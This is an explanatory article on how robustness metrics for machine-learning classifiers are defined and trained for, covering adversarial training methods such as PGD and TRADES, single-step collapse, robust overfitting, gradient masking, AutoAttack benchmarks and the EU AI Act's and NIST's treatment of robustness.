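# Training machine-learning models for a chosen robustness metric: what it requires and what it costs

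## What a robustness metric specifies

Robustness is a trained model's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs change. Some changes are accidental, as when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine whose images look slightly different, or snow covers part of a traffic sign. An attacker can also change inputs deliberately, for example by shifting the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and turn a correct classification into a wrong one. Researchers call the resulting input an adversarial example.

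A robustness metric measures numerically how well a model withstands changes to its input. It specifies which changes the model must withstand and how to count failures. Engineers use these metrics to compare finished models and as training targets. Training is the harder use because a procedure that makes a model robust under one metric can leave it fragile under another, and it may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs or require more data or computation.

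The word "robust" is vague on its own. In *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021) trace several disputes in the research literature to this vagueness. Some researchers had argued that robustness conflicts with accuracy, others that the conflict arises only for perturbed inputs unlike anything in the real data. Tibo and colleagues interpret this as a disagreement less about theory or experiments than about what "robust" should mean.

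### Ordinary training

Most of this research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, for instance a list of pixel brightnesses, and returns one label from a fixed list. Supervised training starts from n examples with known labels and a loss function ℓ, which assigns a larger number to a worse answer. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss as small as it can:

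(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ an input and yᵢ its label. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. The justification is that if the examples are independent draws from the distribution that will supply future inputs, the average over a large sample is a reasonable estimate of the average over those inputs. The usual check afterwards is clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly.

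That argument does not apply to altered inputs. The average weights each input by how often the distribution produces it. Suppose someone changes every pixel in a photograph up or down by one brightness level, in a pattern computed to mislead the model. Such an image almost never appears in a sample from the distribution. The model could misclassify the altered version of every photograph in the test set without any change in its average loss on the originals.

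Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, treat good performance on the training distribution as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They add that assessing robustness in practice requires specifying a domain of changes and a tolerance, which is the amount of performance the model may lose. The tolerance depends on the job, and is far smaller for a model that supports clinical decisions than for a spam filter.

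### Five choices

Five choices specify a robustness metric: the perturbation set, the rule for combining results over perturbations, the rule for combining results over inputs, the definition of a failure, and the procedure for estimating the metric's value.

The perturbation set contains the changes that the model must withstand. Much of the literature defines it as all changes δ whose length in some norm is at most a radius ε (epsilon), so both the norm and the radius have to be specified. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an L-infinity radius of 0.5 lets every coordinate move by up to 0.5 at once. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), so moving one coordinate leaves less room to move the others. The two norms can differ more as the number of coordinates grows. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, and if each one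 moves by ε, the L2 norm of the change is ε × √3072, or about 55ε.

A small ball of this kind does not include changes such as snow on a traffic sign. Tibo and colleagues use a more general definition that assigns each input x a probability distribution Q over altered versions of x. Q can be uniform noise within a ball, or it can be restricted to altered inputs that the real data distribution could produce. They consider the unrestricted version more relevant to malicious attacks and large distribution shifts, while the restricted version may be enough if, for example, only the way of collecting observations changes. Under any definition, the allowed changes should not alter the correct answer. If the radius is large enough, a ball around a handwritten 3 includes images of an 8, and a model is right to change its answer for those.

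The rule for combining results over perturbations can matter more than the set of perturbations. Suppose a model correctly labels 99% of the perturbations of every test input. Its average score is 99%, but its worst-case score is zero because every input has at least one perturbation that the model mislabels. Under a quantile rule that tolerates failure on up to 5% of each input's perturbations, it scores 100%.

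In Tibo and colleagues' notation, ρ(x) is the probability that the label of x stays the same under a random perturbation drawn from Q, and a function H converts that probability into x's contribution to the metric. If H(p) = p, the metric is an average. If H(p) is 1 when p = 1 and 0 otherwise, it is a worst-case metric, because when a classifier picks the largest of several continuous scores, a probability of exactly 1 over a ball means that every point in the ball keeps the label. The quantile rule uses an H(p) that jumps from 0 to 1 at p = 0.95. Metrics based on the probability that a prediction stays correct under a random perturbation are called probabilistic robustness metrics.

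The metric must also specify how to combine results across inputs. The default is an average weighted by how often each kind of input occurs, which can hide low accuracy on a small group. Suppose a model is 98% accurate on a group that makes up 90% of patients and 60% accurate on the other 10%. Its overall accuracy is 94.2%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 60%. Tibo and colleagues' framework has a weighting function for inputs, but its score is a weighted integral with weights chosen in advance. Taking the minimum over groups is a different operation and needs a separate rule.

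Researchers disagree most plainly about what counts as a failure. Some count a failure whenever a perturbation changes the prediction. Tibo and colleagues use this definition because they postulate that robustness and accuracy are separate properties, and they accept that it makes a classifier that returns the same label for every input maximally robust. Others count a failure whenever the prediction under perturbation is wrong. Robust accuracy uses this second definition. It is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the set, and a constant classifier scores badly on it.

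Keeping the properties separate shows whether a poor result comes from instability or inaccuracy. Tibo and colleagues also prove a bound that relates them. If clean accuracy is 95%, the random perturbations change the true class in 1% of cases, and the prediction changes in 4% of cases, then accuracy on the perturbed inputs is at least 95 − 1 − 4 = 90%. Stability alone is a poor training target, though, because the easiest way to achieve it is to make the same prediction for every input.

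Ratio metrics have a milder form of the same problem. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a robustness score that divides accuracy on perturbed inputs by accuracy on clean inputs. A model whose accuracy drops from 50% to 49% scores 0.98, while one that drops from 95% to 85% scores 0.89, despite being far more accurate on both kinds of input.

The last thing a robustness metric specifies is the estimation procedure. A ball contains infinitely many perturbations, and searching them exactly is usually infeasible for a large neural network. Testers instead run an attack, an algorithm that looks for a perturbation that makes the prediction wrong. If the attack succeeds, the input counts as a failure. If it doesn't, a better attack still might, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Proof methods give a lower bound called certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which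 they prove that the prediction is correct and cannot change within the perturbation set.

Tibo and colleagues insist that the success rate of a particular attack only approximates a robustness measure. In their own evaluation, they wanted to measure the distance from each test image to the nearest point where the label flips. They ran three published attacks on each image, searched along the straight line between the image and each attack's output for the point where the label flipped, and kept the closest of the three points. They had also trained a network to generate adversarial examples for their own models, but they left it out of the test because it would have given those models an unfair advantage. The distance they obtained is still an upper estimate of the true one.

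### A worked example

For example, a classifier with two inputs might compute the score s = 3x₁ + x₂ and predict the positive class when s is above zero. The input (0.5, 0.1) belongs to the positive class and has a score of 1.6, so the clean prediction is correct.

Within an L-infinity radius of 0.5, the most damaging change lowers both coordinates by 0.5, to (0, −0.4). The score drops by 0.5 × (3 + 1) = 2.0, to −0.4, so the input fails. In general, the largest drop is the radius times the sum of the absolute weights.

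With an L2 change of the same radius, the most damaging direction is opposite to the weight vector, and the largest drop in the score is the radius times the vector's Euclidean length, 0.5 × √(3² + 1²) = 1.58. The score falls to 0.02 at worst, so the input barely passes, and it would fail at a radius of 0.51.

The final case adds independent uniform noise of up to 0.5 in either direction to each coordinate, u to the first and v to the second. The prediction flips when 3u + v is below −1.6. The possible pairs (u, v) fill a square of area 1, and the pairs that flip the prediction fill a triangle in one corner, with legs of 0.133 and 0.4. The triangle's area is ½ × 0.133 × 0.4 ≈ 0.027, so the noise flips the prediction 2.7% of the time.

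| Metric, all at size 0.5 | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, worst case | lowest score −0.4 | fails |
| L2, worst case | lowest score 0.02 | passes |
| Uniform noise, 5% tolerance | flips 2.7% of the time | passes |
| Uniform noise, 1% tolerance | flips 2.7% of the time | fails |

With the same numbers, a weak estimation procedure would more often than not pass an input that fails the L-infinity requirement. If a tester tries 20 random perturbations and looks for a flip, the chance that none of them flips the prediction is 0.973^20, or about 58%.

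In higher dimensions, random trials become almost useless for finding the worst case. For a linear classifier on the 3,072 coordinates of a small colour image, with all weights equal in magnitude, the worst possible drop in the score under uniform noise of up to ε per coordinate is 96 times the standard deviation of the noise's effect. In practice, a random draw will never come near that drop, but an attack that uses the weights reaches it in one step.

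### Surrogate losses

A training algorithm cannot easily minimise a count of failures. Gradient methods use how the objective changes with a tiny change in each parameter, but a count stays constant until a prediction flips, and then it jumps. Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss, a differentiable quantity that stands in for the metric. A common choice for the positive class is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), which falls smoothly as the score s rises.

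The surrogate can improve while the metric stays the same. Doubling both weights of the classifier above, to (6, 2), raises the input's score from 1.6 to 3.2 and lowers its logistic loss from 0.18 to 0.04. But the line that separates the two classes does not move, so all four verdicts in the table stay the same.

The surrogate loss and robust accuracy can also move in opposite directions. For example, two models might classify the same two positive inputs, each perturbed in whichever permitted way lowers the model's score most. Model A then scores 0.1 and −3, so it classifies one of the two correctly and its robust accuracy is 50%. Model B scores −0.1 on both, so its robust accuracy is zero. But the average logistic loss at those worst points is 1.85 for model A and 0.74 for model B, so an algorithm that minimises the surrogate would select model B. Model B narrowly fails on the input that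 model A narrowly gets right, and its failure on the other input is much smaller than model A's, but robust accuracy does not measure the size of a failure.

Each metric has its own surrogates. Adversarial training computes the ordinary loss on perturbed inputs that an attack finds. CVaR training averages the loss over the worst fraction of random perturbations. To increase the average distance to the nearest label flip, Tibo and colleagues added a penalty to the usual loss that grows when a second network finds a nearby input on which the classifier's output is very different. That penalty is a plausible proxy for the distance, but its formula is different. Anyone who trains on a proxy still has to measure the metric itself on held-out data before claiming an improvement.

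### What a requirement has to state

A usable robustness requirement has to specify the metric, the radius, the threshold, the minimum clean accuracy and the evaluation procedure. For example, a hypothetical medical image classifier might have to reach at least 60% robust accuracy against L-infinity changes of radius 0.01, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and at least 90% clean accuracy. Both would be measured on 10,000 test images from the hospitals that will use the system, with robust accuracy measured using a named attack with a stated computing budget.

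The clause on clean accuracy distinguishes between models that meet the same robustness threshold. Robust accuracy of 60% implies clean accuracy of at least 60%, since an image classified correctly under every perturbation is also classified correctly without one. But one model can meet the threshold with 62% clean accuracy and another with 95%, and few hospitals would regard them as equals. If the metric only counts changed predictions, the clause is also the only thing that rules out a classifier that gives every image the same label. The size of the test set matters as well, because sampling error on a figure of 60% is about one percentage point either way with 10,000 images and about four with 500.

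The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires robustness without specifying a perturbation set, radius, threshold or test procedure. The requirement applies to high-risk systems, which include software for recruitment, credit assessment and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article lists adversarial examples among the vulnerabilities that technical solutions should address where appropriate. It also directs the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

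Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act does not define robustness. They infer from the structure of the relevant article of the Act that robustness covers unintentional problems, such as noise or a shift in the data, while cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks. On this reading, training a model against an attacker's worst-case perturbations mainly addresses cybersecurity, although the machine-learning literature calls it adversarial robustness. The Act is not consistent on this point, because one of its recitals, the explanatory passages before the binding articles, places resistance to such attacks under "technical robustness".

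They also observe that Article 15 does not clarify what part accuracy plays in measuring robustness. It therefore offers no guidance to a provider who could gain ten points of robust accuracy by giving up three points of clean accuracy. They further note that the duty applies to the whole system, whereas most research measures a model. The article allows providers to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, so a system with a good fallback might comply even if its model does poorly on every metric in the table above.

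The vagueness has a reasonable defence, since a single radius for toys, lifts and credit scoring would make no sense, and EU product law habitually leaves such details to technical standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally accepted, the law presumes that its system complies. But the standards are late. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

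The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the European Parliament's briefing gives 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed and do not depend on whether standards have been published. If no robustness standard is ready in time, providers will have to choose a metric and a threshold themselves and defend the choice.

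The closest counterpart in the United States is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. In November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition, SP 2400-102, and invited comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks against agentic systems, which act through software tools. It uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the previous edition used "AI"; ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes the change to an executive order on official vocabulary.

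The predecessor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), reports that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do poorly on adversarial robustness, and that systems optimised for adversarial robustness may lose accuracy and fairness. It concludes that maximising all of these attributes together "may not be possible". In slides for a talk, Vassilev called it "impossible". The report's more cautious wording is safer, because the report also allows that some use cases may have a single best solution.

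Vassilev and colleagues also complain that results on defences routinely can't be compared, because papers use different assumptions and methods. They want researchers to try to break their own defences and to plot accuracy and robustness together. A model on such a plot is on the Pareto front if every available model that beats it on one attribute does worse on another. Suppose that model A has 95% clean and 40% robust accuracy, model B 88% and 60%, and model C 86% and 55%. Model B beats model C on both measures, so nobody should choose C. The plot doesn't settle the choice between A and B, and NIST declines to recommend a level of acceptable risk because it depends on the application. A requirement of at least 90% clean accuracy would select model A, and a requirement of at least 50% robust accuracy would select model B. None of the three models meets both requirements, so engineers who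 needed both would have to do more training.

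## Worst-case accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is hard to train for because a single harmful perturbation makes an input count as a failure, and ordinary training almost never encounters such perturbations. At every step of adversarial training, an attack searches for a perturbation that raises the current model's loss, and the model then trains on the perturbed input.

### The min-max objective

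Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this procedure as a single optimisation problem:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, S for the perturbation set and E for the average over the data distribution. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging permitted perturbation, so finding it means attacking the model. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on those worst-case losses. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied decisions that minimise the largest possible risk.

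If training brought this quantity close to zero, permitted perturbations could fool the model on only a few inputs, whatever attack produced them. But that guarantee depends on finding the true maximum. A neural network, unlike a linear classifier, has no simple formula for this maximum, although the gradient gives a linear approximation of the loss close to the input. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a small change δ raises the loss by about Σ gᵢδᵢ. When each coordinate of δ must stay between −ε and ε, this sum is largest at δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ).

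The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an attack that makes this one jump. It needs one gradient computation and would find the exact maximum if the loss were linear throughout the permitted region. But a neural network's loss often curves too much for that over the radii researchers usually test.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues therefore take several shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one. This attack is called projected gradient descent (PGD), and it descends on the negative of the loss. The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The usual L-infinity radius is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by up to 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses the common training setting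 of ten steps of size 2/255, while Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of the same size.

The attack starts by drawing a random change between −8 and +8 levels for every colour value. It then computes the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image and moves each value by 2 levels, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Finally it projects the result back into the permitted region, which for the L-infinity norm just means cutting off any change beyond 8 levels:

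δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε)

Suppose the change to one colour value starts at +3 and its gradient stays positive. The change grows to +5, +7 and then +9, which the projection cuts to +8, where it stays. If changes to other pixels later make this gradient negative, the change drops to +6, then +4. Ten steps can move a value by 20 levels, enough to cross its whole 16-level range, while seven steps can move it by only 14.

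After the last step, the training algorithm holds the perturbation fixed and updates the parameters as if x + δ were an ordinary training example. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the perturbation maximises it exactly, because the gradient at that perturbation is then a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. But common network components make the loss non-smooth, and the attack only approximates the maximum, so the justification in practice is experimental. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training.

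The attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. It returns one permitted perturbation, whose loss can't exceed the maximum over all permitted perturbations but may be lower if the search stops at a local maximum.

Two studies give evidence of how loose the bound is. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The peaks it reached were far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports a rare direct check, which used an integer-programming solver to compute the exact robust accuracy of small networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. At radius 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a PGD-trained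 network scored 97.66% under attack and 96.7% by exact calculation. An overestimate of about one point is reassuring, but the solver could not handle larger networks, for which an exact figure is most needed.

On CIFAR-10, the wide network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, its clean accuracy was 87.3%, and its measured robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Adversarial training also requires a large enough network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some predicted the same class for every image, although networks of the same size were accurate after ordinary training.

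The lower bound creates a problem for training as well as for testing. The parameter updates can reduce the loss that the search finds either by making the model correct throughout the perturbation set or by reshaping the loss so that the search no longer finds the points where the model is wrong.

### Natural error, boundary error and TRADES

The min-max objective does not show how much of the robust error comes from ordinary mistakes. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two. The robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. Some of the failures it counts are inputs that the model mislabels even without a perturbation, and their share is the natural error, or 100% minus clean accuracy. In the remaining failures the model labels the original correctly and mislabels some point nearby, so its decision boundary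 passes within the radius of the input. The share of these inputs is the boundary error. No input belongs to both groups, and together they contain every failure:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Mądry and colleagues' network had a robust error of 54.2% under twenty-step PGD, made up of 12.7% natural error and 41.5% boundary error. Most of its failures were images it classified correctly until the attack changed them.

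Both terms are counts, so training needs a surrogate for each. Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a score f(x) whose sign is the prediction. The prediction is correct when f(x)y is positive. A boundary failure requires a nearby point x′ whose score has the opposite sign from f(x), which makes the product f(x)f(x′) negative or zero. Now choose a decreasing function φ that is never negative and is at least 1 at zero, such as the hinge loss φ(z) = max(0, 1 − z). Whenever the two scores disagree, φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) is at least 1 for any positive λ. Its largest value over the permitted x′, averaged over inputs, is therefore never smaller than the boundary error. The training objective adds this quantity to an ordinary surrogate for the natural error:

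E[ φ(f(x)y) + max_{x′} φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) ]

TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues built on this, extends the objective to several classes by using the cross-entropy loss for both terms. With β = 1/λ it becomes:

E[ ℓ(f(x), y) + β · max_{x′} ℓ(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Standard adversarial training compares the prediction at x′ with the true label. TRADES compares the prediction at x with the true label, and the prediction at x′ with the prediction at x. The second comparison needs no label, so it can also use unlabelled images. At x′ = x the two predictions are identical and the gradient of their disagreement is zero, so TRADES adds a little random noise to x before the attack's first step.

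Zhang and colleagues prove that their bound on the robust error is tight for some data distribution and some classifier, which does not imply that it is tight for photographs. They describe the extension to several classes as a heuristic, and in the training loss they use λ in place of a function from the theorem. In practice, β is chosen by experiment. They trained an 18-layer residual network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, just under 8/255, and measured robust accuracy with twenty-step PGD.

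| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β increases in this table, each additional point of robust accuracy requires giving up much more clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 6.0, and the last step alone, from 4 to 5, lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.4. Over the whole range, the natural error roughly doubles, from 8.7% to 18.3%, while the boundary error halves, from 64.8% to 31.1%.

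On MNIST, changing the same setting barely affected clean accuracy, which fell from 99.41% to 99.16% while robust accuracy at radius 0.1 rose from 91.09% to 95.65%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the task is easier. They also construct an example in which accuracy and robustness conflict completely. Inputs lie on a line, and the correct label alternates between segments as wide as the radius. A perfect classifier has a robust error of 100%, while one that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 50%. But the permitted perturbations in this example change the correct label, which a sensible perturbation set should not allow, so the example doesn't show whether the loss of accuracy on real images is unavoidable.

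β is not the only dial. Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, varied the training radius and the share of each batch that the attack perturbs. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, the most robust setting they found after 50 trials had 40.0% robust and 70.9% clean accuracy. When they ruled out settings that lost more than 14 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training, the best remaining one had 38.3% robust and 85.6% clean accuracy. The unconstrained search had given up almost 15 points of clean accuracy for 1.7 points of robustness. Few engineers would knowingly accept that exchange.

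### Single-step training and its collapse

A ten-step attack needs ten gradient computations before every parameter update, so adversarial training can take around ten times as long as ordinary training. FGSM needs only one gradient computation per update. For years it was considered a poor attack to train on, because networks trained on it tended to resist FGSM but not stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues saw this at large radii and attributed it to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces.

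Wong and colleagues found that a small change could make the method work. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 and tested them with a much stronger attack, PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from zero | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
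| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The 10/255 run took 12 minutes on one graphics card, and the seven-step run took 69 minutes with the same speed-ups. In Wong and colleagues' own like-for-like comparison, single-step training had 4.6 points lower robust accuracy than PGD training. They describe it as just as effective as PGD training, and it matched the robust accuracy that earlier papers had reported for PGD.

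The two zeros are the more important result. In those runs, accuracy against PGD suddenly dropped to zero during training, even on the training images, while clean accuracy stayed high. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. The single-step loss may not reveal it, because the model can become very good at resisting the specific perturbations that the single step produces.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let t be the distance moved in the direction of the gradient sign, as a fraction of the radius, and suppose the model's margin is 1 − 6t + 6t², where a positive margin means a correct answer. At t = 0 the margin is 1 and falling, so FGSM steps in this direction straight to t = 1, where the margin is 1 again and the attack fails. PGD with steps of a quarter of the radius, the same proportion as 2/255 to 8/255, gets a margin of −0.125 after one step and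 −0.5 after two. These errors are in the middle of the permitted range, where single-step training generates no examples.

Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues argue that training examples need to span the whole perturbation set, whereas a full step from zero changes every value by exactly the radius or not at all. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) disputes that this diversity matters. A version of ten-step training modified to test the claim reached 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% for the standard version. The paper argues instead that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, and the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over shorter distances.

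The 16/255 result does not distinguish between them. A step of twice the radius moves every value with a non-zero gradient to the edge of its range, wherever it started, so the perturbations are both uniform and as long as possible. With a step of 8/255 from a random start, half of the values stop short of the edge, and the typical L2 length is about 82% of the maximum. With a step of 10/255, it is about 89%.

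A random start does not always prevent collapse. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports that collapse returns at larger radii. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only delayed it, from about the 20th pass through the training data to the 70th. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) puts more emphasis on recovering from collapse. In its experiments, FGSM training without a random start stayed usable when a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse, though robust accuracy dipped and recovered several times.

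The simplest remedy is to test a small batch with PGD during training and stop when accuracy collapses. Wong and colleagues recovered 38.86% robust accuracy this way for the zero start and 40.38% for the 16/255 step, but clean accuracy was only about 71% in both cases because training ended so early. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) surveys later methods that try to prevent the collapse. GradAlign penalises differences between the loss gradients at the clean and perturbed inputs, which discourages the kind of curve in the example above. N-FGSM strengthens the perturbation and drops the projection step. Other methods replace the random start with one learned by a second component or one based on perturbations from earlier passes through the data. According to the survey, these methods come without an adequate explanation of why collapse happens, so a run that uses one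 of them still needs periodic checks with a multi-step attack.

### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training has a slower failure, in which robust accuracy on test data declines if training continues too long. Rice and colleagues found this when they repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. Robust accuracy on the test set peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate at pass 100, then declined to 48.6% by the end, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. In ordinary deep learning, by contrast, it is common to train for as long as possible because test accuracy usually keeps improving or at least holds steady.

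They call this robust overfitting and treat it as separate from the single-step collapse. In a collapse, the training attack stops finding failures that a better attack would find on the same images. In robust overfitting, the model becomes more robust on its training images, but the improvement doesn't carry over to new ones.

The decline appeared on every dataset they tried. Under L-infinity attacks, robust accuracy fell from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN and from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5% at radius 4/255. Robust accuracy with TRADES also fell, from 55.9% to 49.4% in their reproduction. Reducing the learning rate more smoothly did not prevent the decline, and it lowered peak robust accuracy. Wider networks did better overall but still lost much of their best performance by the end of training.

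Most of the apparent ten-point advantage of TRADES over Mądry and colleagues' model came from when training stopped. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.61% for TRADES with β = 6 on a large network, compared with 47.04% for the older model, and had credited the new loss. Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% under the same twenty-step attack by using plain PGD training and saving the model at its best point. TRADES still lets engineers choose a balance between clean and robust accuracy, but these results don't show that its loss function produces much more robustness than the older one.

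Using test accuracy to choose when to stop training would bias the reported result, so Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used those instead. On a small residual network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% at the best stopping point in hindsight. They then compared early stopping with common remedies for overfitting, each at its best setting.

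| Remedy | Robust accuracy at the end | Best during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| L1 penalty on the weights | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| L2 penalty on the weights | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout (masking part of each image) | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images) | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels | 52.9% | 59.8% |

When training ran to the end, none of the remedies beat early stopping. The extra images raised peak robust accuracy by about six points, but accuracy then fluctuated so much from one pass to the next that early stopping was still needed to secure the gain. Later methods have improved on this baseline. By late 2020, adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training, had reached 56.17% robust accuracy without extra data, under a stronger attack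 than PGD.

### Defences that hide their gradients

Every robust accuracy figure given so far depends on an attack that follows gradients. A defence can defeat such an attack by making the model's gradients useless, even though the harmful perturbations still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation.

Suppose the linear classifier from the earlier worked example, s = 3x₁ + x₂, first rounds each input to the nearest hundredth. The rounded value is constant almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at its random start. For the input (0.5, 0.1) and an L-infinity radius of 0.5, a random start changes the prediction only about 2.7% of the time, so a tester who runs PGD once will almost always conclude that the input is safe. But rounding barely moves the decision boundary, and the prediction at (0, −0.4) is still wrong, with a score of −0.4.

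Real defences have failed in this way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that seven defences accepted at one leading conference relied on obfuscated gradients and broke under attacks designed for them. Zhang and colleagues list five gradient-masking defences whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 0% and 15%.

Excessive confidence can also hide a gradient. Multiplying both weights of the linear classifier by 100 changes no prediction, but it raises the score of the same input from 1.6 to 160. The gradient of the logistic loss is then proportional to about e⁻¹⁶⁰, which a computer working in single precision rounds to zero. Training can inflate a network's scores unintentionally.

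### AutoAttack and RobustBench

These failures led to demands for a standard test that did not depend on each defence's inventors choosing a suitable attack. The usual one is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the earlier ones, and counts an image as a failure if any attack succeeds. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses AutoAttack for a public leaderboard of robust models.

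The sequence begins with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, so a tester can't weaken it by choosing a poor one. It maximises the cross-entropy loss, which is subject to the problem with inflated scores. The second attack uses the same search but maximises the difference of logits ratio. This divides the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class by another difference between class scores, so multiplying every score by 100 leaves it unchanged. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class instead of maximising a loss within a fixed radius. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps the ones that help. It uses no gradients, so it can make progress against a model whose gradients are zero.

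According to Croce and colleagues, AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for almost all models. An early snapshot of the leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, with entries up to late 2020, shows that clean accuracy can be badly misleading. All of these results are for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, except for TRADES, which uses 0.031.

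| Entry | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Jacobian adversarial regularisation | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| ClusTR (clustering training) | 91.03% | 0.00% |
| Manifold regularisation | 90.84% | 1.35% |
| Restricted hidden space | 89.16% | 0.28% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |

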